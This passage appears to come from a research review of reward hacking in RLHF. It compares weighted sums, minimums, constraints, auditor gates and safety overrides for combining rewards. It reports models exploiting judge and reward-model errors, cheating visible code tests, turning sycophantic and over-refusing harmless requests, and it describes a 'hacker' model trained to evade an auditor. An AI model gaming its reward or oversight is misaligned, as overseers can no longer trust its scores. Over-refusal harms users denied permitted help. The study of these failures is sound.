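| What the experiments varied | The combination rule, with the criteria unchanged | The strength of the training judge |
| Training seeds | Three | One |
| Main weakness | Most of the loss remains after grouping | The evidence about rubric contents is correlational |

Mahmoud and colleagues used a weighted sum in every run, so they could not have detected an effect of the combination rule. The ProRubric study shows such an effect, but it also tests the rival explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. These are the resulting appropriateness scores at 4B.

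| Combination | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion to the weighted sum gained 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 from grouping the original criteria, and coverage did not fall. The new criterion had a large weight, between 17% and 33% of the new total depending on the number of groups, so the result was in effect a better-designed weighted sum. The experiment was also a favourable test of the incomplete-rubric explanation, because the criterion closely resembles what the physician criteria measure. The researchers leave it out of ProRubric for that reason.

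The two explanations are therefore compatible, and fixing both problems yields nearly the sum of the separate gains. The labels also overlap. ProRubric's failure clauses add penalties that the original rubric lacked, although removing most of them lowered performance by only 2.3 points. Even with the added criterion and a better combination rule, appropriateness remained 10 points below the untrained model's.

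Judge errors may account for part of the rest. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives judges biases to study how models exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, reports that models began exploiting injected biases after 68 to 478 training steps, though they never exploited two of the eight. A gold score from a stronger judge can expose this kind of hacking, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking as the gap between the training judge's score and that gold score. But if both judges apply the same incomplete rubric, they can both give a bad answer a high score.

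Grouping criteria could make some judge errors more common. In the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, 36% of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. A ProRubric group is also a criterion with many parts, and the judge gives it a single verdict. The ProRubric study does not report how often its training judge passed partly satisfied groups.

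## Experiments with learned reward models and a gold score

Many qualities that people want in an answer have no checker or complete rubric, so developers train a reward model to predict human preferences. To study how training exploits that model's errors, many researchers use Gao and colleagues' simulation, or a variant of it, in which a large reward model replaces human raters.

### How the simulation works

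Coste and colleagues built a version from public models. They first fine-tuned a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on 10,000 example answers. This model then wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters scored both. They labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred and used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

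A reward model $r$ usually learns from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr).$$

The small models predicted 60% to 75% of held-out labels correctly, which leaves many errors for a language model to exploit. Hacking appears when the small model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

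Human raters often disagree, so Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with a random 25% of the labels flipped. Real rating errors are probably less random. If raters consistently favour long answers, for example, a reward model can learn to reward length as if it were quality.

Experiments of this kind optimize the reward in two ways. One is PPO. The other is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ changes no parameters, and its KL divergence from the starting model has a simple formula:

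$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of 12,500 answers, the most that Coste and colleagues tried, gives a KL divergence of about 8.4. Within one optimization method, researchers can plot the gold score against KL divergence to compare reward rules at the same distance from the starting model.

### Two uses of the minimum

A minimum over several copies of one reward model guards against errors in individual copies. When the rewards measure different goals, the minimum instead keeps a high score on one goal from making up for a low score on another. Copies of one reward model estimate the same quality, so a good answer tends to score well on all of them and the minimum still rewards it. Rewards for different goals can conflict, and an answer that does well on all of them may be very rare. That is why the minimum left the models in the hard maths runs with almost nothing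 to learn from.

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine $k$ copies. The first is the mean, which is an equally weighted sum. The second is the minimum. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda \, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar r)^2 ,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the copies' scores. An invented example with five copies and $\lambda = 0.5$ shows what each rule can prevent.

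| Answer | Scores from the five copies | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.2 from every copy | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Bad, fools one copy | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Bad, fools every copy | 2.5 from every copy | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The mean ranks the answer that one copy of the reward model overrates above the good one, while the minimum and the variance penalty rank it below. None of these rules helps when every copy overrates an answer.

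### Copies of one reward model

Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on identical data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by one of three rules: the mean, the minimum, or a variance-penalized score. With best-of-$n$ and reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules beat the average single reward model. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and about 75% higher with flipped ones. With flipped labels, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but selecting by the minimum or the variance-penalized score did not.

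Hacking was harder to stop with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced hacking but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The minimum and the variance penalty also kept some advantage when the reward models were almost as large as the language model.

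Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. They trained reward models for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news without adding false claims. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, so they could compare reward models that differ from pretraining onwards with ones that differ only in fine-tuning.

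All 25 reward models for a task had similar accuracy on ordinary validation data, but their ratings diverged on the answers that optimization produced, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. On two of the tasks, two models from different runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Combining reward models also worked better when they came from different runs. On Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models and best-of-$n$, a larger evaluator rated the selected summary above one from the starting model 90.0% of the time when the combined models had separate pretraining, 87.3% when they shared it, and 85.3% for an average single reward model.

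The choice of rule mattered less than the variety of the copies. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was best or close to best in most comparisons, while the minimum was worse overall. The minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation slightly beat the plain mean only with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. An equally weighted sum therefore guarded against errors in one reward about as well as the stricter rules did.

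Taking a minimum also requires a common zero point. Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one copy could rate every answer to that prompt two points lower than the others do. The minimum would then always be that copy's score. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

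Coste and colleagues tracked KL divergence and the gold score during a single PPO run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate model roughly to convergence at each strength of KL penalty. The second method requires more training but gives a fairer comparison, because a model partway through a run may not have reached the best reward available at its current divergence.

### Errors that every copy shares

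Eisenstein and colleagues looked for patterns that became more common during training even when the reward came from several reward models that had been pretrained separately. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists, but after training roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes false claims less likely but the summaries less useful.

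All the copies gave these habits high scores, so no combination of their scores could have removed the incentive. Reward models trained on the same preferences can score borderline answers near their training data differently and still make the same mistake on answers far from it, the kind of answers PPO moves the language model towards.

A gold model can also make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues used a large evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models, then repeated some comparisons with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data. They found more hacking when they used PaLM 2. An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models can therefore miss some of the hacking, even if it is larger and more accurate.

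### Constraints against fixed weights

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards with different goals. One measured how closely a reply matched a human-written reference in wording and meaning. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. The gold score was the average of several other text metrics for lexical quality and diversity.

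Training on either reward alone first raised the gold score and then lowered it. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of reward values differed from the two separate turning points. They found this pair by fitting a surface to the gold scores from ten training runs.

The constraint methods then used these values as targets, to stop each reward from rising past the point where it is useful. The constraint in the earlier example instead kept a side reward above a minimum level.

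| Method | What training maximizes | Limit on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (PPO) | The weighted sum, with limited KL divergence | None |
| Cap (All-PPO) | The weighted sum, with limited KL divergence | At most the target |
| Floor (μ-PPO) | Closeness to the starting model | At least the target |
| Exact target (ξ-PPO) | Closeness to the starting model | Equal to the target |

The exact-target and floor versions gave the highest gold scores across five seeds, with the exact-target version slightly ahead at the end. In that version, each reward's weight can vary between −1 and 1. If a reward overshoots its target, its weight can turn negative so that training pushes the reward back down, which a sum with fixed positive weights cannot do.

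The comparison was reasonably fair to the weighted sum, since Moskovitz and colleagues chose its weights from ten initial runs, the same number they used to find the targets. But those weights suited one length of training. When the researchers trained three times as long without retuning, the exact-target method remained more stable than the weighted sum. The targets also needed tuning, since values 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

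It is less clear whether the limits themselves produced the gain, because the two best methods also changed the main objective to staying close to the starting model, GPT-2. The version that kept the weighted sum as its objective and added a cap did worse than both. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but staying close to GPT-2 may also have helped directly, because the gold score measured properties such as diversity that training tends to erode. Training on the weighted sum and stopping at the best gold score would be a useful additional baseline, since both methods already use that score for tuning.

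### A later test of copies and constraints

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, retested several of these methods with newer models. Their gold model had 8 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 774 million and 2.7 billion. They used PPO to train the language model Alpaca-7B against each reward model. The methods they compared included taking the minimum of four reward models' scores, penalizing the variance among those scores, adding a KL penalty, and constraining a single reward.

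Most of these methods still showed hacking. For the runs with several reward models, Dai and colleagues point to the same weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues do, which is that the copies can all overrate an unfamiliar answer. The constraint held the training reward near its target, but the gold score kept changing. Two models can have the same average reward and produce answers of different quality, so a limit on the average cannot guarantee that training stops at a good point. This experiment used only one reward at a time, so it does not test whether a constraint prevents a high score on one goal from making up for a low score on another.

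The paper's own method resembles a piecewise override applied to each token. The reward model learns to predict the next token in its training answers as well as to score whole answers. If the language model chooses a token that the reward model's training data do not support, the method replaces that token's estimated value with the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values.

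The rule is needed because the reward model was far less reliable on unsupported answers. It agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the answers contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they included unsupported ones. In the training runs, the override produced the highest gold score with all three sizes of reward model. An override can therefore reduce hacking when its condition identifies where the reward is unreliable. Taking the minimum over copies can't identify this when the copies all give the same wrong score.

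### A sum that acts like a logical AND

The most direct test of a stricter rule against a tuned weighted sum comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Its method starts by choosing a reference score for each prompt and each reward. An answer counts as good on a property if it beats the reference, and under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$. If the judgments on different properties are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, the probability that the answer is good on all of them is the product. Taking the logarithm gives the reward:

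$$R = \sum_i \log \sigma\bigl(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. When training maximizes a reward $R$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R/\beta}.$$

If $R$ is the log-probability that an answer is good and $\beta = 1$, then by Bayes' rule this is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the answer being good. A smaller $\beta$ shifts the distribution further toward answers that are likely to be good.

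Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The untransformed scores add up to the same total for both, about 4.39 above the references. The first answer has an 81% chance of being good on both properties and the second about 45%, so with $\beta = 1$ the transformed sum favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

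The transformation also limits how much an already good answer can gain. Raising its chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its relative probability by about 10 under the raw reward and by 1.01 after the transformation. A reward model is unlikely to distinguish such answers reliably, so the limit removes an incentive to exploit the model's errors.

The experiments used small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and a larger one to compute the gold scores. For the weighted sum, the researchers tried nine weights on helpfulness, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one that did best on the evaluation measure. The best weight was 0.5 for best-of-$n$ and 0.6 for PPO. An answer counted as a win if its gold scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness were above the starting model's medians.

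The transformed sum had a higher win rate than the weighted sum at matched KL divergence. It already led with best-of-$n$ and at low divergence under PPO, where the models had moved too little for much hacking, and the researchers attribute this lead to the logical AND. At high divergence the weighted sum's win rate fell and the lead became much larger, which they attribute to less hacking with the transformed sum. In separate experiments with one reward at a time, the transformation also reduced two shortcuts, writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

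These results are good evidence that tuning the weights does not provide all the benefits of a nonlinear rule. They are weaker evidence that compensation is the cause of hacking, because the transformation both limits high scores and changes how the rewards combine. Testing a sum of capped rewards without the logarithm would help separate the two effects. The evaluation also suits the method, since it counts an answer as a win only when both helpfulness and harmlessness improve. A developer willing to trade some harmlessness for more helpfulness might score the same models differently. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed errors that it shared with them.

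The reference scores also matter. In an experiment with helpfulness alone, the transformation did worse than the raw reward when the reference was zero for every prompt. The reward levels off before the answers are good if the reference is too low, and the transformation has almost no effect if it is too high. The researchers set the references at the median or a higher percentile of the scores for the starting model's answers.

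The AND effect also requires graded rewards. With yes-or-no rewards, as in Li and colleagues' maths runs, the transformed sum acts like an equally weighted sum.

### Seven rules with no measurable difference

Williams tested seven rules, more than anyone else discussed here, and found no clear winner. The rules were a weighted sum, the minimum, the softened minimum, a variance-penalized mean, a low quantile, the median and the geometric mean. They combined a dozen preference models, one for each principle, all trained on verdicts from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The weights for the weighted sum came from a logistic regression on human preference data.

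Williams first checked how well the combined scores from every rule except the variance-penalized one predicted human preferences in existing answers. These rules were about equally accurate, and all beat a single preference model. Williams then trained GPT-2-medium with each of the seven rules and asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the resulting models' answers. Every rule again beat the single preference model, but the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise.

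This null result about overall preference provides little evidence about reward hacking, because Williams did not measure the reward–gold gap or follow a gold score through training. GPT-4-Turbo could prefer two models equally even if one exploited its reward far more. The comparison of rules also used only GPT-2-medium. Human raters judged larger models, but those models all used either the weighted sum or a single preference model.

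The rules may have given similar results because some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated. An answer that did well on one often did well on others, so the model had fewer chances to offset a low score on one principle with a high score on another. GPT-2-medium may also have been too weak to find answers that scored very differently under different rules. Neither condition holds in the hard maths runs, where a short guess reliably earned one reward and usually lost the other.

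The fitted weights also show a risk of tuning a weighted sum to predict preferences. Only the sycophancy model received a negative weight, because people in the dataset tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. The weighted sum therefore slightly rewarded sycophancy. Williams notes that a developer could set this weight to zero or make it positive, which would lower accuracy on the dataset but might produce a better model. A general preference judge that also favored sycophantic answers would not detect the problem.

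### A subtracted penalty beside a constraint

Two papers from 2026 combine a reward with an estimate of how much an answer exploits it. The first, *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), repairs a language model that has learned to hack its reward. The method compares the model's answers before and after reward training and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents its input with a few active features at a time, then splits this reward into a sum of features. Features unusually strong on known examples of hacking form a "hack" component, $R_{\text{hack}}$, and the rest form a clean one, $R_{\text{clean}}$.

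Beigi and colleagues used these components in four kinds of further training. The first drops the hack component. The second subtracts it with a fixed weight, giving $R_{\text{clean}} - \eta R_{\text{hack}}$. The third maximizes the clean component while an automatically adjusted multiplier keeps the average hack component below a limit. The fourth, distillation, uses no reinforcement learning and instead samples several answers to each prompt, picks the one that scores highest after the same subtraction as in the second, and fine-tunes the model to imitate it. The table shows their results in a simulation with a known gold reward, except for the last column, which comes from a separate test of excessive caution. The gap in the table is the original training reward minus the gold score at the end of training.

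| Method | Gold score | Gap | Original reward | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 5.38 | 23.4% |
| PPO with a stronger KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 5.20 | 18.2% |
| Drop the hack component | 4.21 | 0.62 | 4.83 | 10.8% |
| Subtract the hack component | 4.38 | 0.41 | 4.79 | 8.2% |
| Constrain the hack component | 4.35 | 0.45 | 4.80 | 8.8% |
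| Distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 4.83 | 11.5% |

The fourth column also lists the gold score and the gap. The last four methods scored almost the same on the original reward, so their gaps are fairly comparable. Dropping the hack component removed most of the gap, and penalizing that component removed a little more. The subtracted penalty and the constraint performed almost identically.

The subtracted penalty is a weighted sum with one negative weight. A fixed-weight rule can therefore work as well as a constraint when one of its terms measures the hacking itself. The adjustable multiplier is still more practical because the developer sets a tolerable level of hacking instead of searching for $\eta$. Both methods need around 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, which makes them less useful against a hack nobody has noticed. The paper gives these results without error margins, so the small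 difference between the two methods isn't good evidence that either is better.

### Multiplying the reward by a detector's score

The second paper, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), uses a smooth gate. In the first stage, a language model, the hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small classifier, the auditor, takes the reward model's internal activations as input and learns to distinguish the hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred. The hacker also receives reward for evading the auditor, so the auditor keeps training on new exploits.

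In the second stage, an ordinary language model trains on

$$R = r \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how strict the gate is. The product needs scores that are never negative. If a flagged answer had a score of −2, multiplying by 0.2 would raise it to −0.4 and so reward the exploit.

Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of hacking on three language models. The next table shows results for two of them on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming is how often it writes a program that cheats the visible tests. Higher numbers are better for helpfulness and for programs passing held-out tests.

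| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Code gaming (%) | Programs passing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Mean of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor gate | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

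The gate nearly eliminated the increase in sycophancy and kept almost all the gain in helpfulness. It reduced code gaming by about two thirds, though the rate remained well above the starting model's. The other two language models showed the same pattern. In the third test, the gate cut the average summary length from 341 tokens to 157 and slightly improved the match with reference summaries.

Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers is a useful control because it exposes the model to the same exploits without adding an auditor. It helped less than the gate did, so a separate detector during training adds something beyond the new data. The main comparison does not include a run that subtracts the auditor's verdict from the reward, so it does not show that the gate's advantage comes from multiplication.

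The paper's average scores suggest that subtraction could separate genuine answers from exploits about as well as the gate does. Among answers with high rewards, genuine ones averaged 0.91 from the reward model and 0.89 from the auditor, while exploits averaged 0.89 and 0.21. With these averages, the gate with $\gamma = 2$ gives about 0.72 to a genuine answer and 0.04 to an exploit. Subtracting the auditor's estimated probability of exploitation, $1 - A$, from the reward with a weight of one gives 0.80 and 0.10. The difference between genuine answers and exploits is about 0.7 in both cases. Training results could still differ, since the two rules do not treat low-scoring answers and false alarms the same way.

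Beigi and colleagues found the best results at $\gamma = 2$ for sycophancy and summary length, and at $\gamma = 3$ for code. Higher values made the gate stricter and reduced hacking further, but the models became less useful. At the best values, genuine answers kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. The gate also changed how genuine answers ranked against each other. Their rewards before and after gating had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.75, so some of the training signal about quality was lost.

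The auditor's accuracy during a real run is uncertain. It wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine high-reward answers and missed 5% to 9% of exploits. In a separate test, the chance that it ranked a random genuine answer above a random exploit averaged only 0.82. That is too low to be consistent with those error rates, so the two tests must have used different answers. The auditor stays fixed while the language model trains. Beigi and colleagues expect it to hold up because it has already faced a hacker trained to evade it, but a longer run could find exploits that the hacker never tried.

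An auditor trained on one kind of hacking only partly protected against a very different kind. An auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. The same gate formula can therefore protect well or poorly, depending on whether its auditor detects the exploit.

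## Safety overrides and their cost in helpfulness

A language model can earn a perfect safety score by refusing every request, so developers also train it on a helpfulness reward. If the rule for combining the two rewards puts too much emphasis on safety, the model turns down harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes an extreme case at OpenAI, in which a reward model trained on human ratings scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as useful answers. The language model trained with it had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but too few of them showed a refusal as the wrong answer to a harmless request. The researchers added such examples before running their main experiments. Over-refusal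 can therefore come from a faulty reward as well as from the combination rule, and a safety result means little without a helpfulness result.

### Llama 2's threshold and prompt tags

The override in *Llama 2* (2023) rewards an answer by its safety score if a tag marks the prompt as risky or the safety score is below 0.15, and by its helpfulness score otherwise. In Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but they included only 55% of all the unsafe answers. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would earn their full helpfulness score. The tags make up for some of these misses, but on a tagged prompt, a useful safe answer earns no more than a refusal with the same safety score.

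*Llama 2* does not compare this rule with a weighted sum. Its developers varied the amount of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, alongside about 900,000 helpfulness examples. More safety data greatly improved the safety scores and left the average helpfulness score unchanged. False refusals became more common, but even with all the safety data they reached only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. An average over ordinary prompts can therefore miss most of the helpfulness loss.

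### A threshold that turns harmless answers into failures

Raising the threshold would catch more unsafe answers, but it would also catch harmless ones. Suppose one user asks how to kill a frozen computer program and another asks for something dangerous, and neither prompt has a safety tag. The invented scores below show the reward each answer gets.

| Request and answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Override at 0.15 | Override at 0.30 | Sum (0.65 helpfulness, 0.35 safety) |
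|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, useful answer | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Harmless, refusal | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Dangerous, full answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Dangerous, refusal | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

With the threshold at 0.15, the model gets a higher reward for answering the harmless request and refusing the dangerous one. At 0.30, the useful answer's safety score of 0.25 is below the threshold and becomes its reward, so refusing the harmless request scores higher. The stricter threshold adds no protection here, because refusing the dangerous request already scored higher. A mistaken safety tag would do more damage, since the useful answer would then get 0.25 and the refusal 0.95.

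No weighted sum handles both requests correctly. If the weights add up to one, the useful answer scores higher than the refusal only when helpfulness has a weight above 0.64, and the model refuses the dangerous request only when that weight is below 0.59. This result depends on how well the safety scores separate harmless answers from dangerous ones. If the useful answer had a safety score of 0.50, any helpfulness weight between 0.53 and 0.59 would work.

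### An adjusted multiplier against seven fixed weights

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a constraint method. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, in which a score above zero means harmful. They then maximized average helpfulness while using a Lagrange multiplier to hold the average cost below a limit. They originally aimed to keep every answer's cost below zero, but settled for the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe.

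Three rounds of this training cut the share of harmful answers from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. The model's Elo ratings, calculated from pairwise human comparisons, rose by 238 points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness. But each round also added new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts written to expose unsafe behaviour, so these gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

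A separate experiment compared the constraint with a weighted sum, $r - \nu c$, where $r$ is the helpfulness reward and $c$ the cost. The researchers set $\nu$ to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model's answers with the starting model's. The three highest weights improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and the two lowest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but smaller gains than the adjusted multiplier. The sweep covered a wide range of weights but was coarse, with none tested between 2 and 5.

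Later work has tried to strengthen or replace the limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and instead uses a constraint that should hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights. It also describes two other successors: RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

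### Zero credit for answers that fail a judge

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) used a stricter method, which they call constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO). They sorted prompts into five tasks, including general chat, maths and coding, and harmful requests. Three reward models, for helpfulness, user engagement and safety, covered these tasks, and each task had its own set of pass-or-fail judges. The judges included unit tests for code, a check against verified facts, a safety classifier and a classifier for false refusals.

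CGPO has three versions. The gated version gives an answer zero reward if it fails any judge. Otherwise the reward is the estimated probability that the answer beats a reference answer. The ranking version fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answer that passes every judge. The paired version trains the model to prefer that answer to the lowest-scoring one that fails.

The table compares these versions with PPO after 600 steps from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All figures are percentages. MBPP and HumanEval are programming tests, and AlpacaEval-2 gives the model's win rate against a version of GPT-4 in general chat.

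| Measure | Starting model | PPO | Gated | Ranking | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, no examples in prompt | 51 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
| MBPP, four examples in prompt | 57 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| HumanEval, no examples in prompt | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| AlpacaEval-2 | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Safety violations | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| False refusals | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

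Under PPO, coding scores collapsed when the prompt contained no worked examples. Xu and colleagues call this severe reward hacking. With four examples, however, the PPO model matched the gated model on MBPP. The PPO model could probably still program but had learned to answer in a way that failed the tests unless it had examples to copy.

The gated version had a third as many false refusals as PPO, but its safety violations rose from 3% to 5%. The paired version had the fewest violations and the most false refusals. All three versions used the same judges, so how training used their verdicts had a large effect on the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

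The PPO baseline used one reward model, trained on the merged preference data, at a single setting and without judges, so it was not a tuned weighted sum. In a better-controlled test, Xu and colleagues removed the judges from the gated version and changed nothing else. Coding scores without examples then fell after about 180 steps, much as they had under PPO. The judges clearly helped, but adding their verdicts to the reward with suitable weights might have helped too. Li and colleagues' later maths and programming experiments compare a gate directly with sums of the same signals, but they do not measure safety.

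### Rule scores added to a helpfulness reward

The rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues are themselves part of a weighted sum. A grader model estimates the probability that each of about 20 statements is true of an answer, for example that it refuses, complies or criticizes the user. The total reward is

$$R = r_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i ,$$

where $r_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and $\phi_i$ is the grader's estimate for statement $i$. The statements and their desired values depend on whether the prompt calls for a firm refusal, a sympathetic refusal or a normal answer. A refusal can therefore raise the reward on a dangerous prompt and lower it on a harmless one.

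The researchers didn't choose the main weights by hand. They generated four answers of differing quality for each of about 6,700 prompts, then fitted the weights so that the total reward would rank the answers correctly. They also tried two sets of hand-set weights, one ten times as large as the other. The table shows the results for their medium-sized model. (The column headings in the paper's appendix appear to be swapped, so the table follows its text.)

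| Training reward | Answers without unsafe content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9 | 95.6 |
| Reward model with human safety data | 99.3 | 75.3 |
| Rule-based, fitted weights | 94.5 | 93.7 |
| Rule-based, hand-set weights | 96.2 | 90.3 |
| Rule-based, hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6 | 87.7 |

Compared with training on helpfulness alone, the fitted weights improved safety by 9.6 points and increased over-refusal by 1.9 points. The largest hand-set weights made the model nearly as safe as the one trained on human safety data, with about half as many over-refusals. These scores come from the same kind of automatic grader that supplied the reward. In a human evaluation of a larger model, the fitted weights raised safety from 93.6% to 97.3% and the share of harmless requests refused from 1.9% to 3.0%.

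In another run, Mu and colleagues carried out the closest available test of *Llama 2*'s prompt tags. They dropped the helpfulness reward on all safety-related prompts and trained on the rule scores alone. Over-refusals increased slightly compared with adding the two rewards. The rule scores already penalized refusals of harmless requests, which may have limited the increase. Over-refusals could rise more with a reward that measures only safety.

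### A fixed penalty above a cost limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, retested Safe RLHF against a method that replaces its multiplier with a fixed penalty. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \, \max\bigl(\mathbb{E}[c] - d,\; 0\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the highest acceptable average cost. Below $d$, training increases helpfulness alone. Above it, training uses a weighted sum in which cost has the fixed weight $\lambda$. If average helpfulness can vary by at most $H$ and some policy meets the limit, the best policy exceeds it by at most $H/\lambda$, since a larger violation would cost more than helpfulness could gain. This guarantee covers the average cost, so individual answers can still be unsafe.

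The researchers also trained a new cost model on safe and unsafe labels instead of comparisons between answers. They tested the two changes separately, and people judged the results.

| Cost model | Training rule | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty above limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
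| New | Fixed penalty above limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the rule added 6.3 points of safety with the old cost model and 18.3 points with the new one. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful also rose, so the extra safety did not come only from unhelpful refusals. In another test, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 80 prompts and selected the best by reward and cost. The new method gave 76 safe answers, 27 more than Safe RLHF, and 73 helpful ones, three fewer than Safe RLHF.

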